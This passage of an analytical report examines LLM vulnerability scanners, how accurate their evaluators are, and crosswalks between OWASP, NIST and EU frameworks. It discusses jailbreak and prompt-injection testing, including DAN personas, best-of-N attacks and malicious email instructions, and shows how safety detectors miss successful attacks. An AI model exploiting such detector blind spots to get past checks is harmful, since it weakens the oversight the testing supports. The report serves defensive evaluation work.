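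| Risk (2026) | What the tester must supply | What the test could still miss |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitive Information Disclosure | A secret that the application holds | Secrets that the tester didn't name |
| Excessive Agency | The form of a privileged tool call | Powers that the model has but doesn't use during the test |
| Supply Chain | The project's lists of software packages | A tampered model or dataset from a supplier |
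| Data and Model Poisoning | Saved model files | Hidden behaviour learned from poisoned data |
| Hidden Context Exposure | The system prompt | Leaks of retrieved policies and tool descriptions |
| Vector and Embedding Weaknesses | Planted documents, or the database of stored text | Poor indexing that retrieves the wrong documents |

Even the four open categories require more access for a thorough test. To check output handling properly, a tester needs to see the web page or database that receives the output. To check a spending cap, they need the billing settings or permission to run up a large bill.

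For some risks, reading the code is better than prompting the model. LLMArmor's *OWASP LLM Top 10 Coverage* describes a scanner that never sends a prompt. For Excessive Agency, it looks for agents that have unrestricted tools, can run system commands, or have human approval switched off. These are close to the root causes OWASP lists, and the scanner can find them even if the model doesn't misuse them during a test. It can't measure misinformation, which LLMArmor marks as out of scope.

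### Nominal and effective coverage

Written as fractions, the two kinds of coverage are:

- Nominal coverage = categories with at least one test ÷ categories in the list.
- Effective coverage = failures that the tests reach and correctly detect ÷ failures that the categories describe.

Suppose a scanner works only through a chat window and has tests for all ten risk categories. To keep the sums simple, suppose each category describes ten distinct ways to fail. The numbers below are invented.

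| Risk (2026) | Failures described | Failures reached | Failures detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Injection | 10 | 7 | 6 |
| Sensitive Information Disclosure | 10 | 6 | 5 |
| Excessive Agency | 10 | 2 | 1 |
| Supply Chain | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Data and Model Poisoning | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Unbounded Consumption | 10 | 2 | 2 |
| Misinformation | 10 | 7 | 5 |
| Hidden Context Exposure | 10 | 4 | 3 |
| Vector and Embedding Weaknesses | 10 | 1 | 1 |
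| Improper Output Handling | 10 | 3 | 2 |
| Total | 100 | 32 | 25 |

The scanner's nominal coverage is 10 out of 10 categories, or 100%. It detects 25 of the 100 failures, so its effective coverage is 25%. It detects at least half of the failures in only three categories, and in two it detects none. No test reaches 68 of the 75 missed failures. Tests triggered the other seven, but the scanner's evaluator judged them wrongly.

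The vendor could send ten times as many jailbreak prompts of the same kind without changing nominal or effective coverage. If its scanner also read the application's settings, it might detect seven of the failures under Excessive Agency instead of one, which would raise effective coverage to 31%. Nominal coverage would stay at 100%, so a buyer who compared scanners by that figure would see no reason to pay for the improvement.

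The average can mislead too. For a mail assistant that can send messages, the 10% for Excessive Agency matters far more than the 50% for Misinformation. Some failures may also be impossible in a given product. Promptfoo's *Types of LLM vulnerabilities* points out that a chatbot for a single customer, with no separate user roles, can't have broken access control between roles. The tester should leave those failures out of the calculation and mark them "not applicable" rather than "not tested".

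Testers can't calculate effective coverage exactly for a real product, because nobody has a complete list of the ways it could fail. They can estimate it by planting known faults in an application and counting how many the scanner finds. Nominal coverage is quick to count, which is probably one reason vendors advertise it.

### Reporting the gaps

A scanner can at least report what it did not test. LLMSecTest distinguishes attacks that the application withstood from inconclusive tests and skipped categories. If the application goes offline halfway through a run, LLMSecTest marks the run "INCOMPLETE", whereas a careless scanner might record no harmful replies and report a clean result. LLMSecTest also names the input that each skipped category needs, and it reports on all ten categories at the end of each run.

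The developers also publish their mistakes. One update withdrew three published findings, one of which had reached the maintainers of the affected project. They also concede that a clean result for Excessive Agency can mean "not observed rather than not vulnerable", for example if an application describes an action in words without producing the tool call that the scanner expects. The tool is at a very early stage, but a larger vendor could copy its way of reporting.

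Some vendors already disclose some of the gaps in their coverage. IBM's *OWASP Mapping* for ARES, its attack-testing tool, gives a code for each of the ten risks but marks Supply Chain as "not supported". ARES therefore covers nine risks at most, even though counting the codes would give ten. LLMArmor marks three risks as out of scope, but its table mixes names from the 2023 and 2025 lists, and its ten rows include Insecure Plugin Design but not Vector and Embedding Weaknesses.

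Detectify, which makes a website scanner, claims mostly partial coverage on its *OWASP LLM Top 10* page. For Prompt Injection, it offers tests for template injection, an older flaw in which a web server runs commands that a visitor has typed into a page template. Because a site can have this flaw without using AI, the tests may miss a chatbot that follows malicious instructions in an email. Detectify does recommend a specialised tool for other kinds of prompt injection. The page's table marks System Prompt Leakage as partly covered, but its text puts that risk out of scope.

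Vendors can fairly reply that a mapping is a starting point and not a guarantee. Promptfoo ends its guide by calling the examples "a good starting point", and its plugin documentation advises users to begin with a few tests suited to their application and add more as they learn where the application is weak. OWASP's testing guidance notes that each tool it lists covers only some of the threats. Derczynski and colleagues present garak as a way to explore a system and discover problems, and argue that what counts as a weakness depends on the context. An engineer who uses a scanner this way will find real faults, including some in categories that the scanner covers badly.

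But Promptfoo also promises in its guide that a shorthand will "automatically include all of the OWASP LLM Top 10". A manager or customer may see only the report card. Promptfoo could repeat the caveat there, in a line under Data and Model Poisoning stating that the scan tested for harmful and false output but did not examine the training data.

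## Experiments on detector accuracy and benchmark coverage

A scanner's effective coverage depends on whether its tests trigger a fault and whether its evaluator detects it. Researchers have measured both. They check evaluators by comparing the software's verdicts with those of people who read the same replies, and they check test coverage by sorting the test questions according to the risk each one addresses.

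### Four scanners in 2024

In *Insights and Current Gaps in Open-Source LLM Vulnerability Scanners*, Brokman, Hofman and colleagues at Fujitsu (2024) made what they believe was the first hands-on comparison of these scanners. They ran garak, Giskard, Microsoft's PyRIT and Meta's CyberSecEval against Llama 3 8B, Command R, Mistral Small and GPT-4o, using about 5,000 hostile prompts, and labelled 1,045 attacks and replies by hand. They excluded replies that a person couldn't clearly label a success or a failure, so the tools' evaluators were tested only on the easier cases.

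All four scanners still made notable errors. The worst was garak's 37% error rate in detecting successful attacks. That figure came from one model and one group of attacks, for which the team had labelled replies to only two kinds, Goodside and Misleading. It is therefore a worst case and a poor estimate of how often scanners err in general.

String matching, in which the evaluator searches a reply for set words and applies a fixed rule, caused many of the errors. One of Giskard's evaluators treated the word "unethical" as a sign of refusal, so it marked a jailbroken model's reply as safe even though the reply contained the phrase "able and willing to make unethical content". One of garak's evaluators searched for "ANTI-DAN:" and missed a successful attack because the model had left out the colon.

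A second type of evaluator is a model judge, an LLM that reads the reply and decides whether the attack worked. PyRIT and Giskard relied mostly on model judges and had the lowest error rates, but judges can misapply their instructions. In one test, the attacker asked for two answers, one normal and one jailbroken. The target model refused in the first and explained how to hide digital tracks in the second. The judge identified the advice but classified the whole reply as safe because it contained a refusal.

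Judges can also raise false alarms. Giskard had an LLM write safety requirements for a chatbot, including a way to report problems. The judge then failed the chatbot for lacking one, even though the chatbot had properly refused to help someone hack a school's computers.

### The same scanner in 2026

Some of the same researchers returned to garak with a better design. In *When Scanners Lie*, Erez, Hofman and colleagues (2026) collected about 23,000 replies from three newer models and had two evaluators judge each one. One was garak's default for the attack used, usually a string matcher, and the other was a model judge, Grok-4.1, with one general set of instructions. Both judged the same prompts and replies, so any difference in the attack success rate (the share of attacks that the evaluator counts as successful) had to come from the evaluator.

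The two evaluators gave different verdicts on more than 5% of replies in 22 of the 25 attack categories. In six of those categories, they differed on more than half. To estimate which was right, the team had a third model, GPT-5.2, judge the replies in the 22 categories. Its verdicts matched those of garak's defaults 72% of the time and Grok's 89% of the time. The table shows how much agreement varied.

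| Attack category in garak | Default evaluator's accuracy | Grok-4.1's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading (false claims) | 2.0% | 93.7% |
| MalwareGen (requests for malware) | 20.7% | 95.3% |
| DAN (a jailbreak persona) | 65.7% | 92.3% |
| Package Hallucination (invented software packages) | 90.3% | 96.3% |
| Leak Replay (recited training data) | 88.0% | 79.0% |
| TAP (automatically refined jailbreaks) | 82.1% | 74.6% |

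Random mistakes can't explain an accuracy of 2%, since reversing every verdict would make it 98%. Garak's evaluator and GPT-5.2 probably used different definitions of a successful attack. The Misleading attack was also one of the two behind the 37% figure from 2024, so a single unsuitable evaluator may explain much of that result.

String matching did better than Grok in four of the 22 categories, including Leak Replay. That makes sense, because a model that recites a known text produces a string that software can look for.

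GPT-5.2's verdicts can also be wrong. The lead author labelled 200 replies by hand, and GPT-5.2's verdicts matched 93% of those labels. If that rate held across all the replies, the default evaluators would match a person's labels on between 65% and 79% of replies, and Grok on between 82% and 96%. The ranges don't overlap, so the conclusion that Grok was better overall looks fairly safe, though it depends on one person's labels.

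Replacing the few worst evaluators raised accuracy from 72% to 82% and added only 15 cents to a scan that cost about $15. Replacing all 22 added $5.25 and gave slightly lower accuracy than replacing 17.

### Judging replies that look harmful

Model judges do much worse on borderline replies. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), by researchers in Munich and Montreal, compared the verdicts of four safety judges with 6,642 human labels. The researchers attacked four open models with 100 harmful requests from HarmBench, a widely used safety benchmark. On a subset split evenly between harmful and harmless replies, the judges scored only slightly above the 50% expected from guessing.

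The labelled replies were unusually hard to judge. To save effort, the researchers labelled only replies that another automated judge, StrongREJECT, had already flagged as harmful, which removed the plain refusals that are easy to judge. Suppose a scan produces 900 plain refusals and 100 doubtful replies. A judge that classifies every refusal correctly but only 55 of the doubtful replies would be 95.5% accurate, so the near-chance result is compatible with Grok's 89%. The Munich and Montreal study also tested specialised safety classifiers, some of them built on older models, so a newer general model might do better.

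People judged only 1,437 of the 6,642 replies flagged by StrongREJECT to be harmful, or 22%. (The paper prints 78% beside that count, but it seems to have swapped the percentages for harmful and harmless replies.) Such false alarms inflate the measured success rate of any attack that makes many attempts. One such attack, best-of-N, sends up to 10,000 altered versions of a request and counts as successful if a judge flags even one reply as harmful. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless replies, 100 harmless replies have a 63% chance of producing at least one false alarm. In one comparison, best-of-N had the highest reported success rate of the attacks tested, but the lowest after correction for false alarms.

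On some requests, the four judges agreed almost unanimously but were mostly wrong, so a vendor can't treat agreement between judges as proof of accuracy.

### How an evaluator's errors reach a pass mark

Suppose a scanner sends 1,000 hostile prompts to a chatbot and 200 of them succeed, a true rate of 20%. Its evaluator misses 37% of the successes, which was garak's worst figure from 2024. It also wrongly flags 5% of the 800 failed attacks, a rate assumed for this example.

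The evaluator catches 126 real successes and adds 40 false ones, so it reports 166, or 16.6%. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the general formula, which in a scanner's terms is:

reported rate = true rate × share of successes caught + (1 − true rate) × share of failed attacks wrongly flagged

0.20 × 0.63 + 0.80 × 0.05 = 0.166

If the buyer accepts an attack success rate of up to 18%, the chatbot passes, although its true rate of 20% would fail. The buyer sees the reported 16.6% and the pass, but not the 74 successful attacks that the evaluator missed. The reported rate is only 3.4 points too low because 40 false alarms partly offset the missed attacks. An engineer working through the 166 flagged replies would waste time on the false alarms and never see the attacks that were missed.

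The same evaluator can also make a system look worse than it is:

| True success rate | Reported success rate |
|---|---|
| 0% | 5.0% |
| 5% | 7.9% |
| 20% | 16.6% |
| 40% | 28.2% |

With these error rates, the evaluator overstates true rates below about 12% and understates those above it, so good and bad products look more alike than they are.

An evaluator's accuracy depends on how a model writes, so it can rank two products in the wrong order. Suppose a second chatbot has a true attack success rate of 15%, but its replies are plainer and the evaluator catches 95% of the successful attacks. With the same 5% false alarm rate, the scanner reports 18.5%. The second chatbot fails the 18% pass mark and the first passes, although the second is safer. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) argues more generally that researchers can compare attack success rates only under certain conditions,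 and gives examples of invalid comparisons from jailbreaking.

Sending more prompts doesn't correct for a faulty evaluator. For 166 successes in 1,000 prompts, the usual 95% confidence interval runs from 14.3% to 18.9%. With 10,000 prompts and the same reported rate, it narrows to between 15.9% and 17.3%. Both intervals exclude the true rate of 20% because they account for chance in the choice of prompts but not for the evaluator's errors. According to garak's reporting documentation, its intervals account for these errors when garak has figures for them. "Otherwise, a perfect detector is assumed."

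### Correcting the reported rate

A tester who knows the evaluator's error rates can calculate the true rate from the reported rate. In the example, the tester subtracts the false-alarm rate from the reported rate, then divides by the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate. This gives (0.166 − 0.05) ÷ (0.63 − 0.05) = 0.20. To estimate the error rates, someone has to label a sample of replies by hand. In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, about 200 labels were enough to estimate the true rate to within roughly five percentage points.

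*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction works badly with a poor evaluator. If an evaluator flags 55% of successful attacks and 45% of failed ones, the tester has to divide by the difference, 0.10. A one-point error in the reported rate then becomes a ten-point error in the corrected rate.

*Catching One in Five* (2026) studied a judge that checked AI agents handling customers' transactions and caught only about a fifth of the failure patterns that people had identified. A buyer who sees a 0% failure rate from such a judge can't put any limit on the true rate without independent human labels, because the result could mean either that there were no failures or that the judge couldn't detect the kind that occurred.

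Some of the information that buyers need is becoming available. garak's *Detector Quality Metrics* explains how the project tests its detectors against labelled replies and publishes their precision (the share of flagged replies that are real hits) and recall (the share of real hits that they catch). The project has not tested all of its detectors, and it warns that the scores may mean little for a detector that looks for one exact marker.

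garak ranks detectors by F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, and calls any score above 0.8 "Excellent". A detector with 95% precision and 70% recall scores 0.81, so it would get the top grade despite missing three in ten successful attacks. Recall is therefore more useful than the grade to a buyer deciding how much to trust a pass.

Brokman and colleagues suggest that regulators set a minimum evaluator accuracy for each group of vulnerabilities. A scanner whose evaluator fell below the minimum would not qualify for that group, even if it had tests for it. Vendors would then have a reason to fix weak evaluators, since adding another test would no longer be enough to claim the group.

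### 194,955 questions and the EU Code of Practice

Researchers have also measured coverage directly, though for benchmarks (fixed sets of questions) rather than scanners. The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models, and a Code of Practice explains how they can meet those duties. The Code lists capabilities and tendencies that developers should assess. *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) checked how many of these appear in six well-known benchmarks.

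Gemini 2.5 Flash sorted all 194,955 questions into the Code's categories, with more than one label allowed per question. On average, 61.6% of a benchmark's questions tested a tendency to hallucinate and 31.2% tested a lack of reliability. No question tested whether a model can evade human oversight, replicate or improve itself, or do AI research on its own. Only 31 questions tested offensive hacking, and five tested autonomy.

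The paper's summary presents the 61.6% as a share of the questions relevant to regulation, but its tables yield that figure only as a share of all questions, averaged equally across the six benchmarks. The percentages below come from those tables.

| Benchmark | Content | Questions | Share labelled as testing hallucination |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Exam questions in 57 subjects | 115,700 | 77% |
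| BBQ | Social bias | 58,492 | 7% |
| CommonsenseQA | Everyday reasoning | 10,962 | 83% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | Tasks that models used to find difficult | 6,511 | 36% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Questions written by experts | 2,500 | 74% |
| TruthfulQA | Questions designed to elicit falsehoods | 790 | 93% |

Unlike TruthfulQA, which was built to catch false statements, MMLU is an exam. Prandi and colleagues concede that the MMLU labels count a wrong answer to a factual question as a hallucination, which confuses not knowing an answer with making one up. By that standard, almost any quiz would count as a hallucination test. If the hallucination label didn't apply to MMLU, CommonsenseQA and Humanity's Last Exam, the average would fall from 61.6% to about 23%.

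The labels for Humanity's Last Exam also look doubtful. Gemini put 1,852 of the exam's 2,500 questions under a tendency to use capabilities harmfully, the same number under hallucination, and 1,855 under unreliability. Prandi and colleagues take this as a sign that the exam was designed with future risks in mind. A simpler explanation is that Gemini gave most questions the same set of labels, since academic questions rarely test whether a model would do harm.

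The team checked Gemini's labels against experts' labels on a sample of 597 questions. Agreement was good, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for tendencies. But only 30 of the questions came from Humanity's Last Exam. The sample probably also included none of the five autonomy questions, so it can't show how well Gemini recognises rare categories.

The zeros are easier to believe than the percentages, because there is no reason for an exam in law or chemistry to test whether a model can escape supervision. They are also less surprising, since the team chose benchmarks that developers commonly report and added one newer exam. The zeros show that these six benchmarks can't serve as evidence about loss of control, which matters if a developer offers them as such. They don't show that nobody tests for it, and the paper acknowledges that companies also commission specialised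 and often confidential evaluations from groups such as METR and Apollo Research.

The categories could also have changed. The Code was in draft until July 2025, a month before the paper appeared, and some questions might fall into different categories under its final wording.

Apparent coverage can also grow when question categories are linked to broader risks. Prandi and colleagues linked the categories to four large-scale risks in the Code and found 88.2% coverage for harmful manipulation. Most of that comes from questions labelled as hallucination or bias, so a wrong answer in a history exam could count as evidence about manipulation. Only 642 questions, about 0.3% of the total, had the label for manipulating, persuading or deceiving people. The 88.2% figure also counts some questions twice, because it divides the number of relevant labels by the number of questions, and a question can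 have two relevant labels.

### COMPL-AI and a bank's dashboard

COMPL-AI's developers, at ETH Zurich, the research institute INSAIT and the company LatticeFlow AI, turned the EU AI Act into 18 technical requirements and connected 12 of them to public benchmarks. Even perfect results would leave the other six without a benchmark score, including explainability, environmental impact and corrigibility (whether people can correct the system). The developers state that COMPL-AI is not official software for auditing legal compliance, according to *VERA* (Quériaux, Bachellery and colleagues, 2026). It is also not part of the Act's official standards.

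Quériaux and colleagues built VERA, a dashboard that the French bank BNP Paribas uses to present COMPL-AI's requirements to staff who approve AI systems but don't write code. One review showed why it was needed. Somebody asked about the basis for a score of 0.50 for telling users that they are talking to an AI, and an engineer had to search a 209-line log to find the ten replies that had produced it.

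If each of the ten replies was a simple pass or fail, a score of 0.50 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 19% to 81%. VERA's default bands change at 0.40 and 0.70, so the true rate could fall in any of the three. VERA does calculate intervals for its scores, and its developers describe the bands as policy choices that don't come from the Act, but a manager who sees only a band's colour could easily mistake the band for a legal threshold.

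VERA also combines four security requirements into a single score out of 100, the Trust Factor. Cyber resilience counts for 35%, toxicity for 25%, and privacy and robustness for 20% each. If a run leaves out one of the four, VERA spreads its weight over the others. A model that scores 0.9 on the other three and 0.2 on privacy gets a Trust Factor of 76, but it would get 90 if nobody ran the privacy tests. The table below the gauge lists uncovered requirements, so a careful reader could notice the gap, but somebody who copied only the headline number would miss it.

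In one trial, ten participants, most of them research staff, answered factual questions about one evaluation. They took 30 seconds on average with VERA and 56 seconds with the raw files. Everyone used the two formats in a fixed order, so practice may explain part of the gain. The trial also showed that combining several benchmarks into one score per requirement hid how much the tests had covered. Faster reading is useful to a bank, but it doesn't make the underlying benchmarks more accurate.

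### Whether safety benchmarks measure what they name

A benchmark can have an accurate evaluator and plenty of questions and still measure the wrong thing. Construct validity is how well a score measures the quality it is supposed to measure. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) examined the construct validity of 56 benchmarks using two checks from psychology. Tests of the same quality should give similar results (convergent validity), and tests of different qualities should not (discriminant validity). If a "safety" benchmark ranked twenty models in the same order as a maths exam, it would probably be measuring general ability. The study reports that some safety benchmarks do not adequately measure the concepts they are supposed to.

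Prandi and colleagues cite earlier researchers who found that general capability often explained high scores on safety benchmarks and called this pattern "safetywashing". A vendor could therefore advertise a safety improvement after only switching to a larger model. Capability can make some systems safer, for instance by reducing factual errors, but a more capable model may also be better at carrying out a malicious instruction.

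*Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) applies similar reasoning to HarmBench but starts with a more basic condition, that the benchmark can measure a tendency to refuse harmful requests only if models have a single general tendency to do so. If a model refused to write malware but readily produced propaganda, an average score would describe neither behaviour well. The paper tests for such a tendency using both the pattern of answers within the benchmark and evidence from outside it. It notes that benchmark scores already influence procurement guidelines, although researchers rarely audit what the scores measure.

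Most safety benchmarks also test simpler interactions than those in the products people buy. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) found that 143 of the benchmarks it reviewed (68%) rely on a single prompt and reply. Such a test can show whether a chatbot refuses a direct request for bomb instructions, but not how a mail assistant handles an email containing malicious instructions, because that task involves several steps and access to tools.

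Statistical practice is weak too. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) summarises a review of 445 benchmark papers from 2018 to 2024. Only 16% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, so a buyer comparing scores of 81% and 83% often couldn't tell whether the difference was real. About 27% of the benchmarks drew at least partly on convenience samples, meaning questions that were easy to collect.

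These findings could encourage a company to give up on safety testing, a risk that *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* raises about its own results. A better response is to describe each result more narrowly. "Refused 94% of 400 harmful requests, one message each, as judged by a named model" would look less impressive in a sales document than "94% safe", but a buyer can check it and see what it leaves out.

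## NIST profiles and the tables that match one framework to another

Few suppliers want to run separate tests for every framework a customer might mention. It is cheaper to test once, label the results with OWASP's categories and use a crosswalk to present them under another framework's headings, often NIST's. A good crosswalk saves a lot of duplicate work, but a loose match can make a test result appear to cover a risk that nobody tested.

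### Four functions and a profile

NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023) describes how an organisation can manage the risks of AI. It groups the work into four functions:

- Govern: set policies, assign responsibilities and build a culture that takes risk seriously.
- Map: work out what a system is for, whom it affects and what could go wrong.
- Measure: test for those risks and track them.
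- Manage: decide which risks to act on, and act.

Each function contains numbered outcomes. Under GOVERN 1.1, for example, an organisation understands, manages and documents its legal requirements. Under MEASURE 2.7, it evaluates and documents a system's security and resilience. A company whose chatbot failed every security test would arguably achieve MEASURE 2.7 by documenting the results. Acting on those results falls under the Manage function.

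A profile adapts NIST's AI Risk Management Framework to one setting, such as hiring, or to one technology. Both the framework and NIST's profile for generative AI are voluntary. More than 240 organisations contributed to the framework, according to NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* page.

### Twelve risks and about 200 suggested actions

NIST published its *Generative AI Profile* (NIST AI 600-1) in July 2024. It covers twelve risks that generative AI creates or makes worse.

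| NIST risk | What it covers |
|---|---|
| CBRN Information or Capabilities | Easier access to knowledge about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons |
| Confabulation | False content stated with confidence, often called hallucination |
| Dangerous, Violent, or Hateful Content | Incitement, threats, hate, and advice on self-harm or crime |
| Data Privacy | Leaks or misuse of personal and other sensitive data |
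| Environmental Impacts | Damage to ecosystems from the computing power that AI uses |
| Harmful Bias or Homogenization | Discrimination, worse performance for some groups, and overly uniform output |
| Human-AI Configuration | Over-reliance on AI, emotional attachment to it, or unreasonable distrust of it |
| Information Integrity | Content that blurs fact and fiction, including disinformation campaigns |
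| Information Security | AI that helps people carry out cyberattacks, and attacks on AI systems |
| Intellectual Property | Copying of protected works, and exposure of trade secrets |
| Obscene, Degrading, and/or Abusive Content | Synthetic child abuse imagery, and intimate images made without consent |
| Value Chain and Component Integration | Third-party data, models or software that nobody has traced or vetted |

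The rest of the profile is mainly a list of about 200 suggested actions. Each belongs to one of the framework's outcomes and has tags for the risks it addresses. One action under Measure is to attack the system to test how well it withstands prompt injection, data poisoning and attempts to copy the model, and whether people can misuse it to write malicious code.

NIST sets no pass mark for these actions and accepts that some won't apply to every organisation. Two companies could carry out very different sets of actions, get very different results, and both truthfully say they used the profile.

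### Revisions and drafts

NIST is revising the framework, according to a notice on its website in August 2026. The notice also mentions the AI Action Plan of July 2025, in which the White House told NIST to remove the framework's references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. The instruction does not cover the generative AI profile, but three of the profile's twelve risks deal with related subjects: Information Integrity, Harmful Bias and Environmental Impacts.

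A second AI profile, *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025), is still a draft. It builds on NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, which is separate from the AI framework, and covers the security of AI systems, the use of AI for defence, and protection against attackers who use AI. NIST labelled the December 2025 text an "initial preliminary draft", took comments until the end of January 2026 and discussed it at a workshop that month.

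KPMG (2026) has already told clients that this profile, though voluntary, may become a benchmark for regulators. A supplier that claims to follow "NIST's AI profile" could now mean either a finished document on generative AI or an early draft on cybersecurity.

NIST is also working on control overlays for AI. An overlay selects controls from SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security controls for federal agencies, and adapts them to one kind of system. In *Comment & Save the Date Now!*, NIST promised an update on the overlays at the January workshop. The overlays could be much easier to audit than the profile, because SP 800-53 contains specific controls, such as limiting an account to the access it needs.

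*NIST AI 600-1*, a page on the anonymous site AI Era, reports that NIST published an outline of the overlay for predictive AI in January 2026 but had set no date for the overlays on generative AI and agents. The page is a weak source. It gives the title of section 2.10 of the generative AI profile as "Excessive Agency", which is an OWASP category, but that section is about intellectual property.

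### OWASP's ten entries against NIST's twelve risks

The table below matches OWASP's 2026 entries to NIST's risks based on their definitions. Some matches are debatable, especially those for Excessive Agency and Improper Output Handling.

| OWASP entry (2026) | Closest NIST risk | Also overlaps with | Quality of the match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Injection | Information Security | None | Good: NIST discusses this attack |
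| Sensitive Information Disclosure | Data Privacy | Information Security; Intellectual Property | Good for personal data |
| Excessive Agency | Information Security | Human-AI Configuration | Poor |
| Supply Chain | Value Chain and Component Integration | Information Security | Good |
| Data and Model Poisoning | Information Security | Value Chain and Component Integration | Good: NIST discusses this attack |
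| Unbounded Consumption | Information Security | Intellectual Property | Fair: covers outages and copied models, but not bills |
| Misinformation | Confabulation | Information Integrity; Human-AI Configuration | Good |
| Hidden Context Exposure | Information Security | Intellectual Property | Fair |
| Vector and Embedding Weaknesses | Information Security | Data Privacy | Fair |
| Improper Output Handling | Information Security | None | Poor |

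NIST's Information Security risk is the closest match for seven of the ten OWASP entries and overlaps with two more. Only Misinformation falls outside it. A dashboard that reported results by NIST risk would put most of an OWASP scan under one heading. If a mail assistant passed six of those seven categories and failed Excessive Agency, the dashboard might show 86% for Information Security, even though the assistant could send the user's mail to a stranger.

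OWASP's Excessive Agency is the hardest entry to match to a NIST risk, because none of NIST's twelve definitions mentions an application's tools or permissions. NIST's Human-AI Configuration is close to one of the three causes OWASP lists, missing human approval, but has little to do with a plug-in that can send mail when it only needs to read it.

Five of NIST's risks have no OWASP counterpart: CBRN information, dangerous or hateful content, environmental impacts, harmful bias and obscene content. Jailbreaks can produce some of this material, and OWASP covers them under Prompt Injection, but that entry doesn't cover a model that explains how to make a weapon when simply asked. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Latest NIST Guidance Identifies Generative AI Risks and Corresponding Mitigation Strategies* (2024), a law firm's summary, explains that much weapons information is already public, and that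 NIST's concern is a model helping people without scientific training to understand it. Victims of such a weapon would have no connection to the application, whereas OWASP mainly protects the people who run or use it.

Three more NIST risks have only a partial counterpart in OWASP's list. The list covers false output that misleads someone, but not deliberate disinformation campaigns. It covers trusting a wrong answer, but not emotional attachment to a chatbot. It covers leaked trade secrets, but not the copying of novels or songs. Even Information Security is only partly covered, because OWASP deals with attacks on the application, while NIST also includes AI that helps people attack others.

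Both lists can be right despite these differences, because OWASP wrote for developers securing an application and NIST for organisations dealing with every kind of harm. But any coverage figure depends heavily on which list you start from. All ten OWASP entries have some match in NIST's profile (100%), while only seven of NIST's twelve risks have some match in OWASP's list (58%). A supplier can truthfully quote the 100% figure, and a customer could easily take it to mean that the supplier has dealt with all of NIST's risks.

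The lower figure is also easy to raise without testing anything new. A generous analyst could match Unbounded Consumption to Environmental Impacts, because runaway requests use electricity, and get 67%. OWASP's entry, however, is about outages, bills and copied models. The figure would also be 67% if NIST dropped the three risks related to the White House's instruction, because six of the remaining nine would have a match.

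Commercial crosswalks have the same problem. The Art of Service's *OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 2025 vs NIST Privacy Framework* reports 62% coverage, while the company's comparison in the other direction reports 75%. The first comparison displays "0 Gaps Found" above a paragraph that identifies three gaps. It also analyses only eight OWASP "controls", although the list has ten entries. The company's *NIST AI 600-1* also describes the generative AI profile as having eight controls, although the profile has about 200 suggested actions. This repetition suggests that the company fits every framework to one template. To its credit, the company says it shows customers the matches it considered and rejected.

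### Why matches do not chain

Two frameworks can both have a match in NIST's profile without matching each other. NIST has published a method for crosswalks that makes this easier to see by treating each category as a set and recording whether one set equals, contains, lies inside or only overlaps with another. Secure Controls Framework's *Set Theory Relationship Mapping (STRM) NIST AI 600-1* (2025) uses this method. For instance, it matches GOVERN 1.1 to one of the framework's controls on legal compliance, labels the pair "intersects with" and rates the relationship's strength as 5.

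The label determines whether a match can carry over to a third framework. In the table, A could be an OWASP entry, B a NIST risk and C a category in another list.

| A and B | B and C | What follows for A and C |
|---|---|---|
| A equals B | B overlaps C | A overlaps C |
| A lies inside B | B lies inside C | A lies inside C |
| A lies inside B | B overlaps C | Nothing |
| A overlaps B | B overlaps C | Nothing |

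Unbounded Consumption overlaps with NIST's Information Security because both include attacks that take a system down. Information Security also overlaps with garak's tests of whether a model will write malware. But those tests don't show whether an attacker can run up the bill of a chatbot's owner.

A chain is also unreliable when its middle category is as broad as Information Security, because each narrower category covers so little of it. Suppose the middle category, B, describes 100 failures, of which A shares 30 and C shares 40. A and C could have anywhere from none to 30 of these failures in common. They must have some in common only if their shares of B add up to more than 100. With 60 and 70, for example, they would share at least 30.

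Errors build up quickly when a finding is converted from one framework to another and back. Someone who converted an Improper Output Handling finding to its closest NIST risk, then looked up which OWASP entries belong under that risk, would get seven entries, six of them wrong. Prandi and colleagues' 88.2% coverage figure for harmful manipulation came from a similar two-step link.

### OWASP's appendix and its separate crosswalk

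OWASP's 2026 edition has an appendix with its own matches to other frameworks. Invicti lists the nine frameworks in the appendix. Two are from NIST: the AI framework and the generative AI profile. Three are from MITRE: ATLAS, CWE and ATT&CK, which catalogues attacks on ordinary computer systems. One is a set of AI controls from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body. The other three are OWASP's own and cover agents, data security and scoring the severity of flaws. The 2025 edition linked to other frameworks in each entry. The appendix replaces those links and specifies a version of each framework.

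With the version pinned, readers of the appendix will still know which text OWASP used, even if an outcome number such as MEASURE 2.7 means something new once NIST publishes its revised framework. Pinning can't show whether the match was right or how much the two categories overlap. Unless OWASP updates the appendix, a company could follow it correctly in 2027 and still be using an outdated version of NIST's framework. Like the year in OWASP's codes, the version helps only if people copy it.

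OWASP's *GenAI Security Industry Framework Crosswalk* (2026), released on 1 September, is a separate and much larger resource that links 51 risks from four lists to controls in 25 frameworks. OWASP's release page doesn't state which edition of the LLM list the crosswalk uses. According to Guilherme Junior's *GenAI Security Crosswalk*, the project used the 2025 edition in April, and OWASP's *GenAI Data Security Initiative* still gave that edition in June.

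The April version also came as a software package that let programs look up entries by codes such as "LLM01", which don't include a year. This creates the same problem as Promptfoo's undated presets. If the maintainers load the 2026 list under the same codes, a program that looks up LLM06 will get the controls for a different risk, with no error. The April version matched OWASP's entries to the four functions of NIST's framework but had no file for the generative AI profile, so users couldn't look up which of the profile's twelve risks a finding belonged to.

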